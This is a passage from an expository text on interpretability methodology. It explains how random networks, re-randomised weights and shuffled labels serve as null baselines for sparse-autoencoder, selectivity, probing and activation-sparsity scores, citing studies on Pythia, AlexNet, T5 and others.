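Training usually changes the size of the weights, so a step-0 network and a re-randomised one have weights on different scales. This doesn't affect sparsity scores in the simplest networks. If a ReLU network has $L$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$ multiplies all the activity in the last layer by $c^L$, which leaves the Gini coefficient, the IPR and the other sparsity scores unchanged.

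Pythia and most other language models are transformers, which do not behave so simply. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. If the embedding has length 1 and each of 32 layers adds a vector of length $g$ at right angles to everything already there, the embedding makes up $1/(1+32g^2)$ of the final squared length, which is 76% for $g = 0.1$ but only 3% for $g = 1$. Because a transformer normalises the input to each layer, $g$ depends on the layer's weights and not on the length of the running vector. A network with small weights therefore passes on its embeddings almost unchanged, but larger weights reduce the embeddings' share of the final stream.

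Attention layers, which carry information between tokens, are also sensitive to the scale of their weights. They compare tokens using two weight matrices, then use the exponential function to turn the results into shares that add up to 1. When the weights are small, the layer blends the context almost evenly, and as they grow it concentrates on particular tokens. For example, if two tokens get raw values of 0.1 and 0, their shares are 52% and 48%. Multiplying both matrices by five changes the raw values to 2.5 and 0, and the shares to 92% and 8%.

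If the trained and re-randomised networks score alike and the step-0 network scores lower, training raised the score only by changing the overall size of the weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025; published at ICLR 2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the four controls in the table above to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in all five versions, and trained a separate SAE on the residual stream at each layer they studied. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens and had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. It kept only the 32 largest latents for each token, so L0 was the same by design in every version and could not distinguish them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*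 (2026) does the reverse, using random dictionaries on trained models.

Dictionaries of this size have too many latents for people to interpret by hand, so researchers use a language model. Heap and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B passages in which a latent was active and had it write an explanation of what the latent responds to. They scored the explanation with a test called "fuzzing", in which the language model is given the explanation and passages with some tokens marked, and must identify the passages where the marked tokens activate the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correctly marked passage ranks above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. They scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE.

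In many settings the trained and random networks scored about the same. For Pythia-6.9b, the curves for the trained model, both re-randomised versions and step 0 overlapped, while fresh noise stayed near chance. Random versions of the smallest model did relatively badly, but the gap was smaller for larger models. A related test called "detection", in which the language model only has to pick out the passages that contain an activating token, gave similar results. The SAEs also explained about as much of the variance in the activity of random networks as in that of trained ones, and much more than in activity from fresh noise. On several of these measures the re-randomised networks were closer to the trained model than step 0 was, most clearly in the total activity of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that weight scale is the reason.

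The fresh-noise control shows that the pipeline does not produce high scores for everything. It is easy to beat, though, because it removes every link between the text and the activity. Any network that treats a token consistently has an advantage over it, so the random networks are the more demanding comparison.

The similarity is statistically less exact than overlapping curves may suggest. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the difference between two averages of 100 latents has a standard error of 0.028, and a real gap of 0.03 would be easy to miss. Heap and colleagues report uncertainty over five random seeds for Pythia-70m. Even if every seed gave a new random network, five draws could not produce a p-value below 1/6, and a single draw could not produce one below 1/2. The BERT experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used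 100 random copies. But Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show learned computation, and high averages in random networks are enough to support that claim.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ, and measured this by how widely each latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, in the passages that excite the latent most. The token entropy is

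$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

The entropy of a latent's activity across tokens is 0 bits if the latent fires on only one token, and 3 bits if its activity is spread equally across eight.

Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones, so the gap between them widened in the later layers. In Pythia-6.9b, for example, one latent at layer 20 of the fully re-randomised model fired on "Stark" in the names of a university town, a lighting company and the superhero Tony Stark. This latent is very simple, but Llama wrongly explained it as representing people or entities with authority. In layer 8 of the trained model, another latent fired on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development agencies.

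High entropy alone does not mean that a latent is abstract, since fresh noise gave the highest entropy. In the trained model, some latents spread over many tokens and still had accurate explanations, whereas in the random networks, latents that spread more widely generally had worse explanations. An average fuzzing score hides this difference, because an easy explanation of one word counts as much as a correct explanation of a concept.

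### The dictionary grows with the model

Heap and colleagues used an expansion factor of 64 for every model, so the dictionary grew with the residual stream. Because the number of active latents stayed at 32, the average latent fired less often in larger models. The figures below are calculated from the widths of the Pythia models.

| Model | Width of residual stream | Latents | Average latent fires on one token in |
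|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 49,152 | 1,536 |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 65,536 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-1b | 2,048 | 131,072 | 4,096 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 4,096 | 262,144 | 8,192 |

This makes it hard to say why random networks caught up with trained ones as the models grew. The cause could be the size of the language model or of the dictionary. Scores rose with model size in every version except fresh noise, and Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in a larger SAE are more specific and therefore easier to recognise.

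Two of their checks suggest that dictionary size isn't the whole explanation. On Pythia-160m, they varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128, and the versions kept their relative order. On Pythia-1b, they tried an expansion factor of only 2 with four active latents, which gives 4,096 latents, each firing on one token in 1,024 on average. The SAE reconstructed activity much less well, but the fuzzing scores were similar to those of the full-sized dictionaries. But both checks vary the dictionary within a single model, while the trend is across models. Training SAEs with the same number of latents, say 16,384, on every Pythia model would be a cleaner test.

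### Where the sparse structure comes from

Heap and colleagues used toy models to examine two possible reasons why an SAE can find structure in a network with random weights. The random layers may preserve sparse structure already present in their inputs, or they may create it.

Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of features of which few are active, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

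$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse list $z$ is the same. An SAE can look for the new directions as it would have for the old ones.

A ReLU complicates this only when several features are active at once. If a ReLU network $f$ has no biases and only one feature is active, with strength $z > 0$ and direction $d$, then $f(zd) = z f(d)$, so changing the strength scales the output without changing its direction. When two features are active, the output is generally not the sum of their separate outputs, and the sparse structure is preserved only approximately.

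The same argument explains latents like the one for "Stark". Without attention, a random transformer maps each token's embedding to one fixed vector at every layer. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each layer has at most about 50,000 distinct points. Attention spreads each point into a cloud by mixing in the context, but token identity is still an obvious feature for an SAE to find. Fresh noise removes both the fixed points and the good explanations. The dictionaries for the two smallest models have fewer latents than there are tokens, while those for the other three have more, which could be one reason larger random models do so well. However, the 4,096 latents on Pythia-1b also score well, which suggests that an SAE does not need a latent for every token.

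To test whether random networks also create sparse structure, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs could reconstruct the sparse data with much less activity than the noise. After both datasets passed through a random two-layer network, this difference almost vanished, and even the output from Gaussian noise was fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely. Word vectors and token embeddings also became easier to reconstruct after passing through a random network, though that experiment used only one random seed.

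They leave open which of the two explanations matters more in a transformer. Their fresh-noise control is weak evidence against the idea that layers create sparsity. If layers made noise sparser, reconstruction errors should shrink with depth, but they tended to grow. However, that control uses trained weights, so it does not show what random layers would do to the same noise.

### Measures that do separate trained from random

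Other tests have found clear differences between trained and untrained networks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared the trained Pythia-1b with its randomly initialised step-0 version in *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight measures of SAE quality. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents (an expansion factor of 8) on layer 10. They also trained linear probes directly on the residual stream, without SAEs, to identify properties such as a text's language, its author's opinion of a product or the profession described in a biography. The probes were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the random one.

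The random network reached 84% accuracy because many of these tasks are easy to solve from the words that occur in a text, and a random network preserves that information, as the random copies of BERT did. Training reduced the error rate from the random network's 16% to 6%.

The difference was also large for the SAEs. In sparse probing, a classifier is given only the one or few latents that best distinguish a concept. Latents from the trained model did significantly better than those from the random model, which did about as well as single coordinates of the residual stream, or worse. Another test starts with a classifier trained on texts in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Researchers then switch off the latents most closely tied to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. SAEs from the trained model did much better on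 this test too.

The automatic explanations again scored only slightly better for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues used detection rather than fuzzing, with 14 passages for each latent, ten of them chosen at random. If the random passages don't activate the latent, a judge who always answers "no" is right on 10 out of 14, or 71%, whether the network is trained or random.

The random model scored higher than the trained one on targeted probe perturbation. In this test, an SAE scores well if silencing the latents for one class makes the probe for that class worse but not the probes for other classes. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because the measure records changes in accuracy within one model and the random model's probes start from a much lower accuracy. Other measures are not meaningful for a random network. For example, one standard score measures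 how much of a language model's predictive ability survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activity, but a random network has no predictive ability.

Earlier studies had also applied SAEs to random networks. As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Many latents of the random model responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to odd subsets of a recognisable kind of text, such as computer code, and the team could find no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training adds structure beyond the frequencies of tokens in the data. In 2024, a study led by Karvonen trained SAEs on transformers that play board games, where researchers know exactly which facts about the board matter. The SAEs recovered considerably more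 meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from text because its important concepts need not be rare. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a specific meaning, so sparse structure in text already corresponds to meaning. A knight fork may not be rare in the same way. This would explain why a random network looks good on text and bad on chess, but nobody has varied the rarity of concepts while keeping everything else fixed.

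Some interpretability researchers replied to Heap and colleagues that the result is weak evidence against SAEs, because random models yield mostly single-token features, which are the easiest to explain. The paper's sample latents and entropy measurements fit this description well. Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and say explicitly that SAEs may capture more from a trained model. The reply therefore defends SAEs but not the use of average explanation scores, which on their own still don't show that the latents represent more than individual tokens.

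### Selective units in untrained vision networks

Units can appear specialised even in an untrained network. Monkeys and people have neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects, and researchers have long disputed whether this preference depends on experience. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces, at a threshold of $p < 0.001$.

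Baek and colleagues did not correct for the number of units tested. With a two-sided test at that threshold, 0.05% of units should be face-selective by chance, which is about 22 in this layer. The observed number is more than ten times as high, so chance cannot explain it. The share of face-selective units was 0.008% in the first layer and 0.047% in the second, no more than expected by chance, and around 0.5% from the third layer on. The units also responded more to new faces than to other objects, and less to scrambled faces than to whole ones.

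Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the usual value, and the number of selective units hardly changed. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it has to happen in a ReLU network without biases, because changing the scale of the weights multiplies all of a unit's responses by the same positive number, and their test depends only on the order of the responses.

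Face selectivity fell when the network was trained on ordinary photographs, and rose when Baek and colleagues added their face images to the training set. Even the networks trained on these faces had fewer face-selective units than the untrained ones, although they were better at detecting faces. Judged by the number of selective units, training would seem to have made the network less specialised.

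Similar results exist for number. Jang and colleagues showed pictures of 1 to 30 dots to their permuted AlexNet and found units that preferred particular numbers. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* confirmed this for another untrained network and found that a third of its number-selective units preferred an empty picture. The untrained units' average responses varied more than those of units in a trained network. The untrained units also mostly preferred very small or very large numbers, which suggests that their activity simply rises or falls with the number of dots. A count of number-selective units would miss this difference in preference, which a plot of their preferred numbers would show.

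More recent evidence goes against Baek and colleagues. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, using the images that neuroscientists use to find category-selective regions in people. A unit had to respond more to its category than to every other one, with a $t$ value above 7, and the preference had to hold on a separate set of images. Trained networks of many kinds met this criterion, but none of 20 untrained networks (four architectures with five random seeds each) met it across the three categories. With a threshold of 3, some untrained units qualified, but their preferences did not hold consistently on the separate images.

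Part of the disagreement is about how selective a unit must be to count. A $t$ value of 7 corresponds to a p-value of about $7 \times 10^{-12}$, far stricter than 0.001, so a random network could have many weakly selective units and still fail the stricter test. The disagreement about new images is more serious, because Baek and colleagues reported that their units' preferences carried over. Architecture does not explain the difference, since Dipani and Ratan Murty's example of a preference that failed to carry over also comes from an untrained AlexNet. The two studies used different pictures, and Baek and colleagues had matched theirs for brightness, contrast, size and position, which may be part of the reason. For now, the baseline value of face selectivity in a random network depends heavily on the threshold and the images, so one has to measure it with the same threshold and images used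 for the trained network.

### Random recurrent networks

Sederberg and Nemenman (2019), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties of large populations of neurons*, found selectivity in a network with no visual layers. They were trying to explain recordings from mice that judged whether a train of clicks or flashes was fast or slow. Neurons in the mice's parietal cortex fired differently for the two choices, which seemed to require a specific pattern of wiring. They simulated excitatory and inhibitory cells with random connections and fed them pulses at an average of 8 or 16 per second, scaling the pulses so that overall activity was the same in both cases.

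They then compared each cell's selectivity with the range containing 95% of the values obtained by shuffling the trial labels. By chance, 5% of cells should fall outside this range, but on average about 36% of excitatory cells and 35% of inhibitory cells did. The average strength of the preference, measured as the distance of the area under the ROC curve from 0.5, was 0.04, close to the 0.05 to 0.08 in the recordings. A classifier using the whole network got 69% to 86% of trials right, depending on the network, compared with about 70% to 85% for the mouse data.

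These cells do respond to the frequency of the pulses, and shuffling the labels correctly detects this, but the network had not learned the task. A score can therefore beat shuffled labels by a wide margin and still be no higher than that of a random network. Using a single random network as the baseline is also risky. Across the 14 simulated networks, the share of selective cells ranged from 14% to 82%, so a trained network with 50% could fall well above or well below the baseline, depending on which random network was used.

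When Sederberg and Nemenman changed the pulse rates to 10 and 20 per second, about 22% of cells gained or lost their selectivity. They propose testing their explanation in animals the same way, since cells with purpose-built connections should keep their roles when the details of the task change.

### What a random network can already compute

One objection to all these results is that the structure an SAE or a selectivity score finds in a random network may be real, because the network still transforms its inputs in a definite way. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and say that their SAEs might be faithfully interpreting a simple computation that random networks perform.

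*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) gives the most striking support for the objection. Zhong and Andreas froze the layers of a two-layer transformer at their random starting values and trained only the input embeddings and the matrix that turns the final activity into an answer. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs for networks of width 1,024 and 16. Modular addition used the prime 199. In the retrieval task, the network is given a list of markers with their values and has to output the value that belongs to one marker.

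| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval from a list | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Checking brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The wide random networks solved all four tasks, and their solutions resembled those of fully trained networks. For modular addition, the learned embeddings placed the numbers on circles. In the retrieval task, the attention layers linked each value to its marker and then the query to the right value. Zhong and Andreas explain this by what they call subspace selection. A wide random network computes many things in different parts of its activation space, and training the embeddings steers the inputs into a small part where it already computes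 what the task needs.

Zhong and Andreas's networks needed trained embeddings to do modular addition. When they left the embeddings random and trained only the output matrix, the network got 47.9% of its training examples right but 0.4% of the test examples, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 199 answers. The networks that succeeded were therefore partly trained, so they are not null models for the claim that training produced a solution. Heap and colleagues' re-randomised models that keep trained embeddings differ from these because their embeddings were trained with the original layers, not with the random ones that replaced them.

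Networks with learned embeddings and random layers also have limits. Zhong and Andreas asked networks of width 128 to memorise arbitrary answers to 262,144 pairs of numbers. The fully trained network memorised 80.5% of them and the one with random layers 4.5%. Part of the difference is that the random one had fewer weights to train, but it also stored less information per trained weight (0.41 bits against 2.88). On simple children's stories, networks with random layers produced grammatical but mostly nonsensical text, and they needed to be much wider to match the predictions of fully trained ones.

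Random networks can still serve as a control, even though the objection is right about what they contain. If a score is equally high in a random network, the structure behind it may well be real, but the score is not evidence that training produced it. Zhong and Andreas's networks are more of a problem for the opposite inference, from a low score to the absence of a mechanism. Their frozen matrices are random, so any score computed from those matrices alone will be at its baseline value, even though the network adds perfectly modulo 199.

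## Shuffled labels

Shuffling the evaluation labels tests whether a neuron's activity is related to the classes beyond chance, which was true even of cells in Sederberg and Nemenman's random networks. Training a new network on shuffled labels and scoring it tests instead whether the score reflects the real rule or would result from fitting any data.

### Shuffling labels at evaluation

The worked test on cats and dogs was an evaluation-label shuffle. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) applies a larger one to the accuracy of a classifier that uses recordings of brain activity to guess which of ten digits a person is saying silently. The classifier got 22.6% of 1,000 test trials right. When its predictions were kept fixed and the labels were shuffled 100,000 times, the median accuracy was 10.0% and the 99th percentile was 12.2%. No shuffle reached 22.6%, so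 the p-value was 1/100,001, the smallest that 100,000 shuffles allow. The effect size is more informative. A thousand independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of success, have a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points, so the real accuracy is about 13 standard deviations above the baseline.

The baseline for guessing among ten digits is 10%, but for most specialisation scores the baseline is less obvious and rarely zero. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, gives the general reason: a score that can't be negative has a positive average even when the two variables are unrelated.

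### Baseline values for three scores

The share of variance that class explains, $\eta^2$, has an exact baseline value. After a random permutation, the $n_c$ responses with label $c$ are a random sample from all $N$ responses. If $s_r^2$ is the sample variance of all the responses, the squared distance between the class mean and the overall mean averages $s_r^2(1/n_c - 1/N)$. Multiplying by $n_c$ and adding up over $K$ classes gives $s_r^2(K-1)$. The total sum of squares is $s_r^2(N-1)$, so

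$$\mathbb{E}[\eta^2] = \frac{K-1}{N-1},$$

whatever the distribution of responses and the sizes of the classes. For the two cats and two dogs from earlier this is 1/3, which agrees with the three possible splits: $(0.96 + 0.02 + 0.02)/3$.

Mutual information, which Morcos and colleagues used as a cross-check on their selectivity index, measures how much the class reveals about the response. To estimate it, one sorts the responses into $R$ bins and counts how often each bin occurs with each class. Random unevenness in these counts looks like information. If class and response are unrelated, $2N$ times the estimate roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $(K-1)(R-1)$ degrees of freedom, and the mean of that distribution is its degrees of freedom. The baseline value is therefore about

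$$\frac{(K-1)(R-1)}{2N} \text{ nats.}$$

The approximation needs at least a few expected samples for every combination of class and bin, and $R$ should include only bins that the neuron's responses fall into.

The class selectivity index has no such simple formula, but one can estimate its baseline for a ReLU neuron with standard Gaussian input. The neuron's mean response is $\mu = 1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.399$ and its standard deviation is $0.584$. With $n$ samples per class, a class mean has a standard deviation of $s = 0.584/\sqrt n$. The largest of $K$ class means then exceeds $\mu$ by about $e_K s$, where $e_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard Gaussian draws (1.54 for 10 classes and 3.24 for 1,000). The average of the other classes falls short of $\mu$ by $e_K s/(K-1)$. Putting these into the index gives

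$$\mathrm{SI}_0 \approx \frac{e_K s\,\frac{K}{K-1}}{2\mu + e_K s\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}} .$$

For 10 classes with 50 samples each, this is $0.141/0.911 = 0.155$. The class means are slightly skewed towards high values, which raises the result to about 0.16.

| Classes | Samples per class | Variance explained | Mutual information, 10 bins (nats) | Class selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.018 | 0.081 | 0.16 |
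| 10 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.25 |

The last value uses the Gaussian approximation, and correcting for the skew would bring it to about 0.27. With 50 samples per class, the number of classes hardly affects the first two scores. It does affect the selectivity index, because the index uses the largest class mean, and the maximum over 1,000 classes is higher than over 10. An index of 0.2 is far above the baseline in the second row but below it in the third.

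This matters for ImageNet, whose standard validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) computed the index for every channel in the blocks of a ResNet-50 throughout its training on ImageNet. The 0.25 in the table is probably too high for that network, because the study first averages each channel over all locations in the image, which reduces the spread of responses relative to their mean. Finding the right figure would require shuffling the actual responses.

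The baseline can also change during training, because it depends on the ratio of a neuron's standard deviation to its mean, which is larger for sparser neurons. Suppose a neuron gives 1 on a random 2.7% of inputs and 0 on the rest. With 10 classes of 50 samples, the class in which it fires most often by chance has about 3.3 responses and the others average 1.1, so the baseline is about 0.5 instead of 0.16. Training that made neurons sparser without relating them to the classes would therefore raise their class selectivity. Shuffling the trained network's labels would detect this effect, whereas a comparison with an untrained network would not. One can also choose each neuron's preferred class on half of the inputs and compute the index on the other half, so that the difference between the class means averages zero for a neuron with no preference.

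### Repeating every choice that used the labels

Recomputing the selectivity index automatically repeats the choice of favourite class, but other choices are easier to forget. For example, the most selective neuron in a layer should be compared with the most selective neuron in each shuffle. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this to SAE latents by comparing the largest difference in mean activity between two kinds of text with the largest differences under random labels. It uses the raw difference because dividing by the standard deviation made the statistic larger under random labels than under real ones.

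When researchers fit a direction to labelled data, they also need to refit it for each shuffle of the labels. Otherwise the real labels have an advantage, because the direction was fitted to them. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) looks for a direction in a language model's activity that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale, in five levels of 15. Permuting the labels while keeping the direction fixed gave strong evidence for the ordering, but rebuilding the direction from each set of permuted labels gave weaker evidence. This is expected, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a fitted direction can separate even random groups. For example, if the vectors for 60 roles all had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the difference between the means of any two random groups of 30 would separate those groups perfectly.

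*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) similarly found that, for directions that influence a model's answers, refitting on shuffled labels was a stricter test than drawing a random direction with the typical spread of the model's activity. It was stricter because refitting shows what the fitting procedure can produce when the labels carry no information.

### Tokens from the same document

A permutation test assumes that every relabelling is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Tokens from the same document violate this assumption because they share a topic and style, a language model processes each one in the context of those before it, and they often have the same label.

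Suppose 100 articles of 500 tokens come from ten newspapers, ten articles from each, and a neuron responds to sport, which all the newspapers cover equally. If the responses to two tokens from the same article have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of a newspaper's mean response is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in an article. Even for $\rho = 0.05$ this factor is 26, so the 5,000 tokens from one newspaper are worth only about 190 independent ones. By the formula above, the neuron's selectivity index for newspapers will be about 0.08 by luck alone. Freely permuting the tokens destroys the correlation and gives a baseline value of 0.02. The neuron would then appear to prefer one newspaper, by about ten standard deviations.

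Block permutation avoids this error by moving labels between whole articles, so that all tokens in an article still share one label. The null distribution then includes chance differences in which newspaper printed more of the sampled sports articles. But block permutation allows fewer relabellings. Six documents can be split into two classes of three in only ten ways, so the p-value for a selectivity index can't fall below 0.1, however many tokens the documents contain.

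When labels change within a document, one can shuffle whole sequences of labels between documents. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for networks that track a changing state, such as the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements. Three objects have six possible orders, so random guessing is right 16.7% of the time, while a classifier given only the position in the sequence is right 17.7% of the time. Probes trained on the shuffled sequences scored between 17.5% and 17.9%, which shows that the shuffle preserved the effect of position and removed everything else. Probes trained on the real labels were at least 93.8% accurate.

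In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), the blocks are groups of test items about the same scenario, and each item has one of four labels. Each shuffle randomly swaps the four labels for one another, separately for each group, so items in a group that shared a label still share one. The researchers refitted their classifier in each of 1,000 shuffles, and where they had used the labels to choose its settings, they chose the settings again with the shuffled labels.

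### Control tasks

Sometimes a shuffle should preserve word identity. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe's own ability to learn. They gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same at every occurrence. These labels have no grammatical basis, so the probe has to memorise them. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task its "selectivity", which is unrelated to class selectivity.

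The difference is hard to interpret when the representation makes memorisation easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74.5% accuracy on random word labels, only 19.8 percentage points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A vector that identifies a word contains enough information to look up any label assigned to that word, so high accuracy on the control task may not be due to the probe alone.

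*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to positions in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether transferring a hidden state from the chain will recover the right answer. States from early positions succeed more often. One control gives every position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed the shuffled control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they detect more than position.

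### Training on false labels

A control task trains a new probe on random labels and leaves the network unchanged, whereas a training-label shuffle trains the network itself on random labels. Doshi, Das and colleagues used a partial shuffle in *To grok or not to grok*. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the 9,409 possible questions in modular addition with $p = 97$, after replacing the answers to 35% of the training examples (about 1,650) with random numbers. No rule gives these false answers, so the network can learn them only one by one.

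Without regularisation, meaning any measure that discourages overfitting, the network reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the false ones, and answered nearly all new questions correctly. Each neuron's inverse participation ratio (IPR) was averaged over the Fourier transforms of its two sets of input weights and its output weights. The distribution of these averages across neurons had two separate peaks.

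Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time to find out what each group did. Removing the neurons with the lowest IPR first steadily reduced accuracy on the false labels, while accuracy on new questions and on the true labels stayed high. When they removed those with the highest IPR first, the network lost its ability to answer new questions but kept the false answers for longer. These results are much stronger evidence than a histogram with two peaks because they connect IPR to what the neurons do.

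With enough weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, accuracy on the training set settled at about 65% and accuracy on new questions reached 100%. The network was giving the true answers to questions for which it had seen only false ones, and almost all the low-IPR neurons had disappeared.

Batch normalisation also helped the network ignore false labels, but it left the distribution of IPR nearly unchanged. The network still had low-IPR neurons, but it had learned to multiply their output by small numbers. Rescaling doesn't affect the IPR, so the score did not reflect this change.

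The two groups are also less distinct than the names "memorising" and "generalising" suggest. With little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons also cancel small errors in the periodic solution, which affects the loss but hardly changes accuracy. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a later study of modular arithmetic with noisy labels, found that dividing up a network could improve its answers to new questions, but memorisation and generalisation remained deeply entangled at the level of neurons. A high IPR is therefore good evidence that a neuron contributes to the periodic solution, but a low IPR is weaker evidence that it only memorises.

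### Sparse activity without a rule to learn

Activation sparsity behaves very differently from the IPR under this control. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured the share of activations that were non-zero in the ReLU layers of transformers. In T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter language model, this share was about 50% at initialisation, as expected when inputs to a ReLU are equally likely to be positive or negative. After training it averaged 2.7%, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. Dead neurons did not cause the drop. In the first layer of a trained T5, every neuron fired on some tokens, but 93.5% of neurons fired on fewer than a tenth of tokens.

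Compared with the untrained network, this is an enormous effect. It would be natural to conclude that the network had learned to represent language with a few relevant neurons at a time. Li and colleagues tested explanations of this kind on a vision transformer with 12 layers, which they trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in 21,000 classes. They changed the training data in three ways:

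| Training data | What is left to learn | Non-zero activity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, 50%, 70% or 100% random labels | With 100%, only individual images | Under 10% in every layer |
| Images of random pixels | Individual images | Under 10% in every layer |
| New random images and labels at every step | Nothing | About 10–20% in the middle layers, less in the first four |

In the last experiment, the network never saw the same example twice, so it could not memorise. Its activity still became far sparser than at initialisation.

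With entirely random labels, the first five layers became sparser than with real ones and the last seven became denser, so comparing the two layer by layer could still reveal something about what the network learned. But the fall from 50% to below 10% doesn't, since it happens whether or not the labels follow a rule. A score much better than an untrained network's is therefore not evidence that the score reflects the rule. Similarly, networks that had memorised random labels also passed Filan and colleagues' shuffle test for clusterability.

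Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the way training starts. Suppose the last layer multiplies the ReLU activity by a random matrix with columns $v_i$, and training minimises half the squared distance between the output and a target $y$. For a neuron with a positive input $p_i$, the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = p_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(p_j)\, v_j\cdot v_i - v_i\cdot y .$$

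Averaged over the random matrix, the second and third terms are zero and the first is positive. Gradient descent therefore tends to reduce the activity of every active neuron at first. The argument's only assumption about the target $y$ is that it is independent of the matrix, so it applies equally to true and false labels. It holds only at initialisation, because training soon makes the matrix depend on the labels, and it doesn't explain why sparsity reaches a particular level. Li and colleagues present the link to training dynamics as a conjecture.

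Their experiments with two-layer networks also show why a control network trained on shuffled labels has to be trained in exactly the same way as the original. On 60,000 random images with fixed random labels, the share of active neurons was highest for networks just wide enough to fit the labels, and lower for narrower and wider ones. Higher learning rates gave sparser activity. If the control network had a different width or learning rate, one could mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of the labels.

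### Sparsity in current language models

Later work has also found strong sparsity in newer language models. *BitSparse* (2026) measured it in models that square the output of a ReLU, which keeps the exact zeros. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose quickly from about 50% to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H, with 8 billion parameters, it averaged 92.7%. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports an average of fewer than 30 non-zero activations per layer in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but that model's training objective directly penalised activity.

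Most current models use smoother nonlinearities that almost never give an exact zero, so L0 is useless for them. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how much activity a model can do without. Its rule keeps the smallest set of entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction $p$ of the total and sets the rest to zero. For the list (0, 0, 3, 4) and $p = 0.5$, it keeps only the 4, which gives a sparsity of 75%. The paper defines a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it retains 99% of its accuracy. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, critical sparsity tended to increase with model size, though it varied considerably between tasks.

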